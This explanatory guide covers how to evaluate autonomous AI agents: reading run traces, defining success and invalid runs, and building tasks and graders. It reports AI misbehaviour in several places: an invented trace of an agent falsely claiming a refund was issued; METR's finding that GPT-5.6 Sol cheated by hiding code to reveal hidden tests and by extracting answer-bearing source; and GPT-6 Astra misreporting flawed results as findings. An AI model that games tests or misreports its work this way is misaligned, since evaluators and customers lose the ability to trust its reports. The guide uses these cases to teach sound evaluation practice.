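# Evaluating autonomous agents: defining task success, reading run traces and gating releases

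## What an agent run is and what its trace records

An autonomous agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop and chooses its own next step until it stops. A tool is any function the model can call by name, such as a database query, a web search or a payment. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the agent harness or scaffold, passes the model its inputs, executes its tool calls and returns the results. Companies use agents to write code, do research, operate computers and answer customers. They need to know how often an agent succeeds, what it costs to run and what mistakes it makes, especially before a new version replaces the old one.

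Suppose a shop has a customer-support agent that can look up orders, read the refund policy, issue refunds and send email. The shop's engineers test it on 200 tasks. A task is one test case with fixed inputs and written success criteria. In one task, a customer's kettle arrived broken and the customer is entitled to a $38 refund. A run is one attempt by the agent at one task. The engineers run each task five times, so a full test produces 1,000 runs. Each run leaves a trace, which is the full record of its messages, tool calls, tool results, any visible reasoning, timings and token counts (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). The outcome is the state of the environment when the run ends, which here means whether the shop's database contains the refund. A grader, which can be code, a model or a person, checks the run against the criteria.

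These definitions largely follow Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, which calls a run a "trial" and a trace a "transcript". Other writers call a trace a "trajectory" or "log". Anthropic also points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together, so a model needs testing again when its harness changes.

### Why runs are harder to judge than answers

A question-and-answer test has one input and one output, whereas an agent run has many steps, and early mistakes affect later ones. If each of 20 steps had a 98% chance of being correct, independently of the others, only about 67% of runs would be free of mistakes. Real agents do better than this when they notice and repair their errors, and worse when one wrong step leads to another. A failure can also appear many steps after its cause. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026), which compares agent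 software with classical operating systems, gives the example of a stale memory record at step 3 that causes a failure at step 18.

Agents also change the environment they work in. After an agent issues the refund in the kettle task, the order will still be marked as refunded in a second run unless the engineers restore the database first. The grader has to check that database too, because the conversation alone doesn't show whether money moved.

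There may be several correct ways to complete a task. The refund agent can read the policy before or after it reads the order, and a grader that requires one sequence will fail good runs. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a task in τ2-bench, a test built on simulated customer service, because it found a loophole in an airline's policy and reached a better solution for the customer than the task's criteria allowed for. The written definition of success has to specify whether the operator wants its agent to use loopholes.

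An agent can act differently each time it attempts the same task. It may pass one task nine times in ten and another only half the time, so a single run of either is weak evidence of how reliably the agent passes it. The shop therefore pays for five runs of each task.

Averaging over many runs gives a pass rate, which measures how often the agent fails but not why. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 runs by agents built on nine models, on 71 hacking exercises. Some of the failures had little to do with skill. One agent refused to comply in 10% of its attempts, and another set off the model provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. A pass rate counts these runs the same as those in which the agent tried and could not find the answer. Telling them apart requires the traces, many of which were as long as a novel.

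### A run that ends in a false report

Here is a short invented trace from the kettle task.

| Step | Record | Content | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Input | Customer asks for a refund on order 4417; the kettle arrived broken | – |
| 2 | Model call | Requests `get_order` for order 4417 | 1.4 |
| 3 | Tool call | `get_order` returns code 200: paid, $38.00, delivered six days ago | 0.2 |
| 4 | Model call | Requests `issue_refund` for order 4417, $38.00 | 1.6 |
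| 5 | Tool call | `issue_refund` returns code 200: "confirmation required", refund number empty | 0.3 |
| 6 | Model call | Requests `send_email` with the refund template | 1.5 |
| 7 | Tool call | `send_email` returns code 200: sent | 0.4 |
| 8 | Model call | Final message: "Refund issued." The model stops | 1.9 |
| After the run | Database query | Refunds for order 4417: none | – |

The run failed because the query came back empty, and the verdict depends on the outcome rather than on what the agent claims. The agent reported at step 8 that it had completed the task, so this is a false success (the section on scanners and language-model judges covers how common these are).

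The run went wrong at step 5. The payment service returned HTTP 200, the code a web server uses to signal that it handled a request, but the response contained no refund number and required a confirmation that the agent never gave. The agent continued as if the refund had gone through and emailed the customer to say so. *Towards an Agent Operating System* states that "HTTP 200 is not correctness evidence." A dashboard that counts failed requests would show nothing wrong with this run, since all three tool calls returned 200.

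A grader that searches the final message for "refund issued" would make the same mistake as the dashboard and pass this run. So would a grader that checks whether the agent called `issue_refund` with the right amount. The database query catches the failure, but an engineer has to read step 5 to learn what to fix.

### How a trace is built

Tracing tools usually store a run as a tree of spans. A span records one operation's start, end, status and some descriptive fields, and it normally has a parent span for the operation that triggered it. In *A^2E* (2026), which describes an auditing engine for agents, the top span represents the whole run, and the spans below it represent increasingly specific activities. A reader can use the tree to see which call led to which, where the time went and where two runs of the same task diverged. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a study of how to locate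 faults in agent runs, reports that a typical run has tens to a few hundred spans, with 64 in one representative run of a database assistant.

The main attempt at a common vocabulary comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines formats for the measurements software emits about itself. Its semantic conventions for generative AI standardize the names of spans and their fields. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows an `invoke_agent` span at the top and, under it, a `chat` span for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call. The kettle run would be recorded as eight spans: one `invoke_agent` span of 7.3 seconds (ignoring the harness's own overhead), four `chat` spans and three `execute_tool` spans.

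When a run crosses from one program to another, its records need a shared identifier. *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026), a paper on accounting for the cost of agents, points to the standard W3C Trace Context header. Following a run without a shared identifier is laborious. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system in which five agents each write their own log, and anyone following a request across them has to join the logs afterwards.

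OpenTelemetry's generative-AI conventions are unfinished. OpenTelemetry moved them into their own repository in June 2026, and the repository still had no official release by 21 August, according to Wang (2026) in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the software vendor TrueFoundry. On 4 December the developer Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, found everything in the repository still marked "Development", which means that field names can change. The database company Greptime (2026) lists changes to the generative-AI part in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including one that replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. The field for tokens written to a cache contains `cache_creation` in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* but `cache_write` in Holloran's post. A query for one name will silently skip every trace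 that uses the other, so an operator who compares agent versions over several months should store the version of the conventions with each trace.

Vendors have adopted the conventions anyway, but unevenly. Anthropic added trace export in this format to its Claude Platform as a public beta in October 2026, according to Smith's *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026). Among coding agents, OpenTelemetry's walkthrough lists full traces for VS Code Copilot, but only log events and metrics for OpenAI's Codex. Vendors also structure their data differently. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) reports that some emit typed spans for agents, functions and handovers, while the Messages API records tool calls only as blocks within the message history, so a reader has to go through that history to rebuild the run. Connecting a new agent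 framework to the conventions takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), and the project has begun testing whether agents can do much of that work.

### What a later reader needs

A trace can follow the conventions fully and still be useless for grading. By default, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* leaves out instructions, user messages and model outputs, because they are often large and may be sensitive. Tool arguments and results are also opt-in. Under those defaults, the trace of the kettle run shows eight spans of reasonable length, no errors and a normal stop, but it omits the reply at step 5 and the false message at step 8.

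There is little reason to leave content out of the trace when a test suite uses invented customers, and OpenTelemetry describes pre-production environments as suitable for recording content directly on the spans. For live traffic, it recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference on the span.

The table lists the information someone needs to judge a run months later, and what OpenTelemetry's agent and tool spans provide for each item.

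| What to log | Field in the conventions | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model requested and model that answered | Yes, for both | A provider's switch to another model looks like a change in the agent |
| Versions of prompt, harness and tools | One field for the agent's version; instructions and tool definitions opt-in | Nobody can trace a better or worse result to a particular change |
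| Inputs, including the starting state of the environment | Messages opt-in; none for the starting state | Nobody can repeat the run or tell a hard task from a broken one |
| Tool arguments and results | Opt-in | A bad request by the agent and a bad reply from the tool look alike |
| Final state of the environment | None | The agent's own report becomes the only evidence of success |
| Tokens and time | Yes | Cost is guesswork, and a slow tool passes for a slow model |
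| Errors and stop reason | Yes, for the operation and the model's output | A run that hit a limit looks like one the agent chose to end |

The version field in the table is a single string, so it helps only if the operator ties that string to one fixed combination of prompt, harness and tools. The stop reason records only why the model stopped generating text, so the harness has to log when it ends a run because of a time limit or a cap on steps.

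Input token counts from different providers are not directly comparable. Providers cache parts of a prompt that recur from call to call and charge less for them. Holloran found that OpenAI's count of input tokens includes the cached ones and Anthropic's leaves them out. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens with 9,000 read from the cache, OpenAI's count would be 10,000 and Anthropic's 1,000. Under the conventions, the count should include cached tokens, so an engineer who copies each provider's number unchanged will get a chart that makes the Anthropic call look much smaller than it was. Holloran also warns that if a span covers only the last attempt, a rejected request followed by a successful one looks like a single fast call.

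Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, but this text may be missing from the trace, or the provider may return only part of it. According to Greptime, release 1.41 of the conventions added reasoning tokens, but a token count measures only the amount of reasoning, not its content. Even the complete text is limited evidence of why an agent acted as it did. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on agent traces and their foundations, separates what influenced a decision from what supports it. A tool result can influence an agent without justifying what the agent does next. If the agent had written "the refund went through" before step 6, the reader would know that it had misread the reply, but not why.

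The same survey found few reports of traces being protected against later alteration. This is a practical concern for any agent that can write to the disk that stores its log.

### How operators evaluate in practice

The most detailed account of practice is *Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025). Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, and they based their main findings on the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. When asked how they evaluate, 74% named human review, 52% a language model as judge and 42% rule-based checks. Respondents could choose more than one method, and 39% combined a model judge with human review.

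Only 31 people answered that question, so the shares represent about 23, 16 and 13 respondents. A standard 95% interval for the first share runs from roughly 57% to 86%, so human review was probably the majority practice among people like these. The gap between model judges and rules is only three respondents. The sample also leans towards the researchers' own professional networks, and the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the numbers as fixed prevalence rates, and the field may have changed in the year since they collected the data.

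Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had no curated set of tasks with expected outputs. They relied instead on A/B tests (giving different users different versions), user feedback and monitoring of live use. Of the five that did build a test set, one started from scratch with expert labels and four drew on material they already had, such as logs and support tickets. One obstacle was the time needed to collect and label data, which took months in regulated fields. Another was slow feedback. A team whose agent handles insurance approvals learns of a mistake when money is lost or a patient's approval is delayed, whereas a coding team can compile and test its agent's work within minutes. The teams that used a model as judge all kept people involved, sending low-confidence cases to experts and also sampling some of the high-confidence ones.

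Seventeen of the 20 teams had written their own agent software instead of using a framework. Ready-made tracing for the popular frameworks doesn't cover that software, so these teams have to create the spans for their tool calls themselves.

Human review was practical partly because a person was already involved in the run. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents ran for at most ten steps before someone stepped in, and 47% for fewer than five. Often the agent proposed an action and an expert approved it, so checking the agent was part of using it. The shop's refund agent, by contrast, pays customers without anyone's approval, and its engineers will see a mistake like the one at step 5 only if they look for it.

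## Deciding what counts as success, failure and an invalid run

The kettle run fails under any sensible rule, because the customer never got the money. Other runs are harder to classify. Suppose the shop's full test has 1,000 runs (all the shop's numbers are invented). In 40 runs, the sandbox, an isolated copy of the shop's systems for testing, went down partway through. In another 140, the database didn't hold the right refund at the end. In the remaining 820 it did, but in 60 of those the agent paid out without checking that the person asking had placed the order.

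The success rate could be any of four numbers.

| | Outages count as failures | Outages left out |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check optional | 820 of 1,000 = 82.0% | 820 of 960 = 85.4% |
| Identity check required | 760 of 1,000 = 76.0% | 760 of 960 = 79.2% |

All four rates are calculated correctly from the same traces. They span 9.4 points, but chance alone would move a rate from 1,000 independent runs by only about 2.4 points either way. "The agent succeeds 82% of the time" is therefore ambiguous without written rules for how to treat outages and skipped checks.

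The choice of rule also affects costs and trends. If the test cost $240, each success cost 29 cents when the check is optional and 32 cents when it is required. Suppose the engineers then change the prompt and repeat the test, again with 40 outages. The new version reaches the right state in 800 runs and skips the check in 10 of them. If outages count as failures, the success rate falls from 82.0% to 80.0% when the check is optional but rises from 76.0% to 79.0% when it is required. A team that picked its rule after seeing both results could justify keeping either version.

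### What to write down

A verdict is the label (success, failure or invalid) that a run receives under the written definition. Here is a template for that definition, filled in for the refund agent.

| Item | Question to answer | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Required outcome | What must be true when the run ends? | The database holds one refund, for the right order and amount, and the customer has an email that agrees with it |
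| Forbidden side effects | What must stay as it was? | All other orders, refunds and customer records; nobody else receives an email |
| Required procedure | Which steps must happen whatever the result? | Before `issue_refund`, the agent asks for the postcode on the order and compares it |
| Limits | How much time and money may a run use? | 20 model calls, 3 minutes of the agent's time, $0.50 in model fees |
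| Handing over or refusing | When is it right not to finish the job? | Hand over above $100 or if the postcode doesn't match; refuse if the policy allows no refund |
| Invalid runs | Which faults outside the agent void a run? | An outage in the sandbox log; a simulated customer that departs from its script; a task with no correct answer |
| Disputes | Who decides, and what happens to the decision? | The head of customer support, without knowing which version made the run; the ruling goes into this table |

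Some of these entries follow an Anthropic example in which a refund agent must verify the customer's identity, refund no more than $100 and finish within ten turns of conversation.

Success should require evidence that the agent could not have produced by accident. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks*, Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel (2026) gave agents 35 tasks, each requiring them to install a program-analysis tool and run it on an open-source project. Agents sometimes stopped after printing the tool's help text or trying it on a toy file. The researchers therefore counted a run as a success only if the output included something specific to the project, such as warnings that named its files. Success rates based on the agents' own judgments were consistently higher than those the researchers found by hand.

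In one run the agent made the opposite error. It obtained three correct warnings, then took an out-of-date status message to mean that its environment had failed, and never recognized that it was done. Bouzenia and colleagues recorded a failure, but the run might have counted as a success under a rule based only on the final state. In the shop example, the equivalent would be an agent that issues the refund and then tells the customer that it couldn't. The customer would write again and might be paid twice, which is why the required outcome includes an email that matches the database.

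If the definition includes the required procedure, the 60 runs without an identity check are failures, even though the money went where it should. The kettle run would fail too, since its trace contains no question about a postcode. The section on forbidden routes covers when an operator should judge the route at all. Either way, before anyone runs the test, the definition should state whether the route counts.

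The engineers have to record the correct result for each task, including whether the agent should hand the claim to a person. If they count only completed refunds as successes, an agent that pays everyone scores well on the tasks where a refund is due, and an agent that rightly hands over a $140 claim gets no credit. If they count every handover as a success, an agent that hands over all 200 tasks scores 100%. In the kettle task, the customer is entitled to $38 and has the right postcode, so handing over is a failure.

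Time and money limits turn slow or expensive runs into failures and make agents comparable. Bouzenia and colleagues allowed every agent five hours and $2 per task. A limit should correspond to something the operator cares about, such as how long a customer will wait. If engineers choose a limit for convenience, the pass rate will partly reflect that choice.

Anthropic's test for a clear task is that two experts in the field should independently reach the same verdict on it. Any ambiguity adds noise to the results. The shop can test its own definition by having two people grade the same 30 traces separately. Wherever they disagree, an entry in the definition probably needs rewriting. Anthropic also advises that the task description make clear everything the grader checks. If the postcode rule is in neither the agent's instructions nor the policy it can read, the 60 skipped checks are the shop's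 mistake.

### Runs that say nothing about the agent

A run is invalid when a fault in the environment, the task or the grader prevents it from measuring the agent. Both people and agents mistake invalid runs for failures. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, asked models to do some of its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe how GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs could not return any answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A written rule for invalid runs would have required Astra to check first whether each run had enough tokens to finish.

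Engineers can also void too many runs, because they tend to look for reasons to void failed runs but not successful ones. Suppose the shop's engineers find a slow database connection in 20 of the 140 failures and void them. The success rate rises from 85.4% to 87.2% (820 of 940), but the same slow connection may have affected a hundred successes. The engineers can avoid this by using the sandbox's log to mark invalid runs before they see any verdicts, and by applying the mark to successes and failures alike. The log also has to record what caused each fault, because a run counts as a failure if the agent itself brought the sandbox down, for example by sending the same query thousands of times.

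Even a genuine outage can distort the success rate. Had the 40 lost runs finished, the agent would have succeeded in between 820 and 860 of 1,000 runs, or 82% to 86%. Using 85.4% means assuming that the lost runs would have gone like the others, which is reasonable if the outage struck at random. But if it struck at the end of the day, while the engineers were running the eight longest tasks, all five runs of each are lost and 85.4% is the rate for the other 192 tasks, which may well be easier. The simplest remedy is to repeat the lost runs. If that's impossible, the shop should report how many runs it voided and which tasks they came from.

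### One model with three time horizons

The largest published effect of a verdict rule comes from a June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR, an independent non-profit that tests AI models, measured the model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model succeeds half the time.

To estimate it, METR needs tasks of many lengths. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the number of coding tasks at over 100, taking people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR's method fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success p falls as the human time t rises:

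p = 1 / (1 + exp(b ln t − a))

Fitting the curve gives a and b. The chance of success is one half when b ln t equals a, so the time horizon is exp(a/b). If a model does well on short tasks and badly on long ones, its curve crosses one half somewhere in between.

METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. It counted a run as cheating if the model improved its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task ruled out. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR then calculated the horizon in three ways.

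| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and 71 and 270 both fall outside the interval around 11.3. Such an interval covers only the uncertainty that remains after someone has chosen a rule, so it doesn't show how much the choice mattered. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of the model.

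The few long tasks explain most of the spread because they largely determine where the curve drops below one half. If the cheating runs on those tasks count as successes, the curve hardly falls within the range of the data, so the crossing point is an extrapolation. METR considers 270 hours well outside the range in which its tasks give reliable results.

Excluding cheating runs tends to inflate an agent's success rate, because it tends to remove runs that would otherwise have failed. An agent is probably more likely to look for a shortcut when the legitimate route isn't working. Suppose an agent attempts a task ten times. It succeeds four times without cheating, fails once without cheating and cheats in the other five runs. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure and 90% if it counts as success. Excluding the cheating runs gives four out of five, or 80%, which is much closer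 to the rate when cheating counts as success. If an agent cheated every time it was about to fail, excluding those runs would give it a perfect record.

Evaluators should void a run lost to an outage but keep a cheating run in the count, because cheating always depends on what the agent does and an outage normally doesn't. In METR's data, excluding cheating runs left several of the informative long tasks with no runs at all. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

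Counting cheating as failure can also bias the estimate, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly without the shortcut. The 11.3-hour figure could therefore understate its ability. This matters little to the shop, which wants to know how often its agent does the job within the rules, but a great deal to METR, which wants to know what a model could do, including for someone who doesn't mind the shortcuts. METR relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend, to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve the text before publication under a confidentiality agreement, but METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result.

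METR also believes that the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often a model cheats. An operator who wants to count cheating as failure should therefore tell the agent which actions are forbidden. All three estimates also depend on whether METR found the cheating runs, an issue covered in the section on forbidden routes.

### How high to set the bar

People can agree that a run was valid and honest but disagree about whether the work was good enough. The best evidence of this comes from programming agents, whose code can pass its tests even when no colleague would accept it.

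SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 problem reports from open-source Python projects. An agent writes a patch, and the grader runs the project's tests. The patch passes if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares this rule with the judgment of the projects' maintainers. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 of the problems. They decided whether they would merge each patch into the project, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

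The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%. A model whose patches they merged 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Averaged over the models, the adjusted merge rate was 24 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

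Maintainers rejected some patches over style or the project's conventions. Other rejections were more serious because the patch did not solve the reported problem or broke other code, even though it passed the tests. METR also tried a less strict standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. Scores were still roughly half of those from the tests, so objections to minor details can't explain the whole gap.

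The time horizon also depends on whether success means passing the tests or being accepted by the maintainers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, it was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. Both figures are rough, because most SWE-bench tasks are short and similar in length. The study is good evidence that the two standards give different levels of performance, but weak evidence that they give different rates of progress. The merge rate rose by 9.6 points a year less than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5, and the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only the models that had led the field at release.

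The study has several limitations. The agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, which human programmers normally get, and METR does not claim that they were incapable of mergeable work. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and agents have improved a lot since. The maintainers had no automatic checks to help them, but METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which made their reviews more lenient. The gap varied from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, so what maintainers find acceptable differs between projects.

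Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. This was rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 problems and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one problem, although METR had not chosen the patches at random.

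"Would an expert accept it?" is a weak rule for judging success, because only 68% of patches that projects had already merged passed a second review. No one can apply the experts' standards consistently until they are written down.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the coding company Cognition. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task. The criteria cover whether the patch works, breaks anything, passes the project's build and style checks, and stays within its scope, as well as the quality of the code and of the agent's own tests. The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker if failing it would stop a merge, and as a non-blocker otherwise. A patch passes if it meets every blocker.

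One task is to add a helper function that prints warnings and to route every warning in the program through it. Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text, so no test of the program's present behavior would have caught the problem. But if somebody later changes where the helper sends its output, only the first line will go to the new place. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch failed.

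In October 2026 Cognition made FrontierCode stricter, with 43% more blockers (*FrontierCode 2.0*, 2026). Some of them concern thoroughness. If the request mentions a bug in one part of the code and a neighboring part has the same bug, the agent has to fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score of the eight models Cognition compared under both versions, but its score fell from 54.6% under version 1.1 to 45.5% under version 2.0. Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%, and SWE-2 went from third place to sixth.

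A chart that combined the two versions would show a sharp drop in scores, even though the models were the same in both columns. The stricter criteria caused only part of the drop. Cognition also chose harder tasks, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines than those of version 1.1. Outsiders can't separate the two effects because Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a review of the previous version, marks the benchmark "Not enough info".

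FrontierCode's thoroughness criteria seem to contradict Anthropic's advice that the task description should make clear everything the grader checks. Cognition deliberately leaves some requirements unstated, because people who delegate work do the same. The two approaches are compatible if success is defined by what a competent person would know from the same materials. A programmer can find the neighboring bug by reading the code, but an agent cannot guess a file name that only the grader knows. The agent can fairly be held to the postcode rule if it is in the policy document, even though the shop's customers will never mention it.

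Epoch AI judges models' work by whether it would accept the same work from an employee. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Epoch gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. People graded the results against a rubric, a list of points that the work should satisfy. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, satisfied 65% of the points on average. Hong and colleagues write that if a person had submitted the work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision on every task. In November Epoch repeated the test with newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of general capability.

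The result is "none" partly because of how Epoch maintains the test. Epoch had removed a task that asked for a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If tasks are dropped once models can do them, models will keep failing the ones that remain. This approach is sensible for finding out what remains to be automated, but it would be a poor way to measure how much of Epoch's work a model can do.

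How strict the success criteria should be depends on what happens to the work afterwards. If a programmer reads and corrects every patch, passing the tests may be enough to make an agent useful. The shop's refunds go straight to customers, so its criteria have to include everything a careful colleague would require before sending the money.

### Pass or fail against partial credit

Epoch's 65% is an average of partial credit. Hong and colleagues warn that it doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, since they may have earned the easy points. The models could suggest promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could carry out.

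The same average rubric score can correspond to very different shares of fully correct runs. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted points and an agent averages 95%. An imperfect run misses at least one point and so loses at least 10%. Since the average loss is 5%, at most half the runs can be imperfect. At the other extreme, 5% of the runs miss every point and the rest are perfect. The share of fully correct runs could therefore be anywhere from 50% to 95%. If the agent meets each point 95% of the time, independently of the others, the share is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With an average of 65% on the same rubric, the share could be anywhere from zero to 65%.

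Partial credit also lets good results on some criteria offset a serious failure on another. The refund agent could stay within its limits, write a clear email and refund the right amount, but send the money to the wrong person. With ten equally weighted points, that run might still score 80% or 90%.

A pass-or-fail verdict avoids both problems, but it throws away information, especially when nearly every run fails. In Epoch's October test, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra would both have scored zero, although they satisfied 65% of the points on average. Hong and colleagues note that such work can still help a person who checks it and fixes the mistakes. The Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI systems can complete real freelance projects, has a similar limitation. The best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). We can't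 tell from the rate alone whether the failed projects also got better, or whether a typical failure would now take a person ten minutes or ten hours to repair.

FrontierCode combines the two approaches. A patch that misses any blocker gets zero, and one that meets them all gets partial credit according to the weighted criteria it satisfies. Good style can therefore no longer make up for a serious fault. But the average score now depends on both how often the agent passes and how good its passing patches are. A score of 45.5% could mean that half the patches pass with an average quality of 91%, or that 60% pass with an average of about 76%. Lu and colleagues therefore define a separate pass rate as well. The scoring also doesn't separate near misses from complete failures, so the patch with the badly printed warning gets the same zero as an empty file.

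Choosing the weights also requires judgment. Lu and colleagues call rubric design inherently subjective, since the maintainer has to decide which criteria block a merge and how much each of the others counts. Anthropic's refund example includes a check on whether the agent showed empathy. If the shop gave that check a weight of 20%, a new version of the agent that wrote warmer emails could outscore the old one while making more mistakes with money.

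For the refund agent, a pass-or-fail verdict is the better basis for the success rate, because someone still has to step in when a refund is 90% right. The engineers should also store the result for every entry in the definition. The 60 runs without an identity check then appear as failures marked "refund correct, check missing", and fixing the prompt may be enough to correct them. If the head of customer support later decides that orders under $20 need no identity check, the engineers can use the stored results to apply the new rule to the old runs and compare both versions of the agent under the same rule. If they have kept only the verdicts, they will have to run the old version again.

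## Building tasks and graders that apply the definition

The shop's engineers have written down what counts as success, but they still need tasks and graders to apply that definition. Each task should make it clear whether a run meets the definition, and the graders should determine this correctly from the run's evidence. A fault in the tasks or graders changes the measured success rate even if the agent stays the same.

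### Writing the tasks

Anthropic advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. A small set is enough at first because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, but many teams put off testing because they think they need hundreds of tasks. Good sources include the bug tracker, the support queue and the checks that engineers already make by hand before a release. The shop might start with 30 tasks and grow the set to 200 as the differences between versions get smaller.

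The kettle task could begin as a support ticket from a customer who received an email about a refund but never got the money. An engineer would copy the order into the test database, replace the customer's details and write a script for the simulated customer, including the postcode to give if the agent asks for it.

*Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) suggests having two experts each write a grader from the task description alone, before any agent has run, to check that they would reach the same verdict. Any solution that passes one grader should pass the other. If one expert accepts only a refund to the customer's card and the other also accepts store credit, the description or the policy needs a sentence about store credit.

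Task authors easily miss such gaps because they already know the answer. Anthropic describes an example from Terminal-Bench, a set of programming and system-administration tasks. The task description asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests looked for it at a specific file path. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), which presents an automatic auditor for benchmarks, reports that most unstated assumptions are in the instructions rather than in the reference programs, which are more complete because they usually come from working code. Bercovich says some authors create gaps on purpose by starting with a prompt that works and deleting words until the agent fails, which makes the task a test of guessing.

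Sometimes the policy itself is ambiguous. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) identifies seven simulated airline tasks for which the policy doesn't settle a single correct answer. The maintainers of τ³-bench, a revision of the same tasks, changed 29 of the 50, including all seven. But in two tasks that depend on the same clause, they set opposite answers, allowing a workaround in one and refusing it in the other. They did this by changing the simulated customers' instructions, not the clause, so the next task author will face the same question. If the shop's policy allows refunds "within 30 days" without saying whether the period starts at purchase or delivery, the head of customer support should correct the policy, because the live agent reads it too.

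### Cases where the agent should not act

Tests that only reward taking an action encourage the agent to take it too often. When Anthropic built tests for web search in its chatbot, it included questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. The shop's suite needs a similar mix. Suppose a refund is due in 130 of its 200 tasks, the agent should refuse in 40, and it should hand over to a person in 30.

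These cases need careful grading, because an agent that does nothing can pass as one that correctly declined to act. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in τ-bench, an earlier customer-service test. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asked for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and a run passed if the database stayed unchanged. An agent that returned empty responses therefore scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

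If the grader checked only the database, an idle agent would pass 70 of the shop's 200 tasks, or 35%. The engineers should also require something that only a working agent produces, such as an email that gives the correct reason for a refusal, or an entry in the staff queue with the order number for a handover. They can then run an idle agent through the whole suite and confirm that it scores zero.

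### A reference solution and some broken ones

Each task needs a reference solution, which is a known correct run that passes every grader. For the kettle task, a script can look up the order, ask for the postcode, check it, request the refund, confirm it and send the right email. If the script passes, the task is solvable and the graders accept at least one correct run. *LongCLI-Bench* (2026), a set of long programming tasks, also requires the tests for the requested change to fail on the starting state, and discards any task that still breaks either rule after three rounds of repair.

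The script should work only from information the agent can get. If its author types in $38 instead of reading the price from the order, the script will pass even when `get_order` returns no price. For this reason, Bercovich treats a reference solution that jumps straight to the answer as a warning sign.

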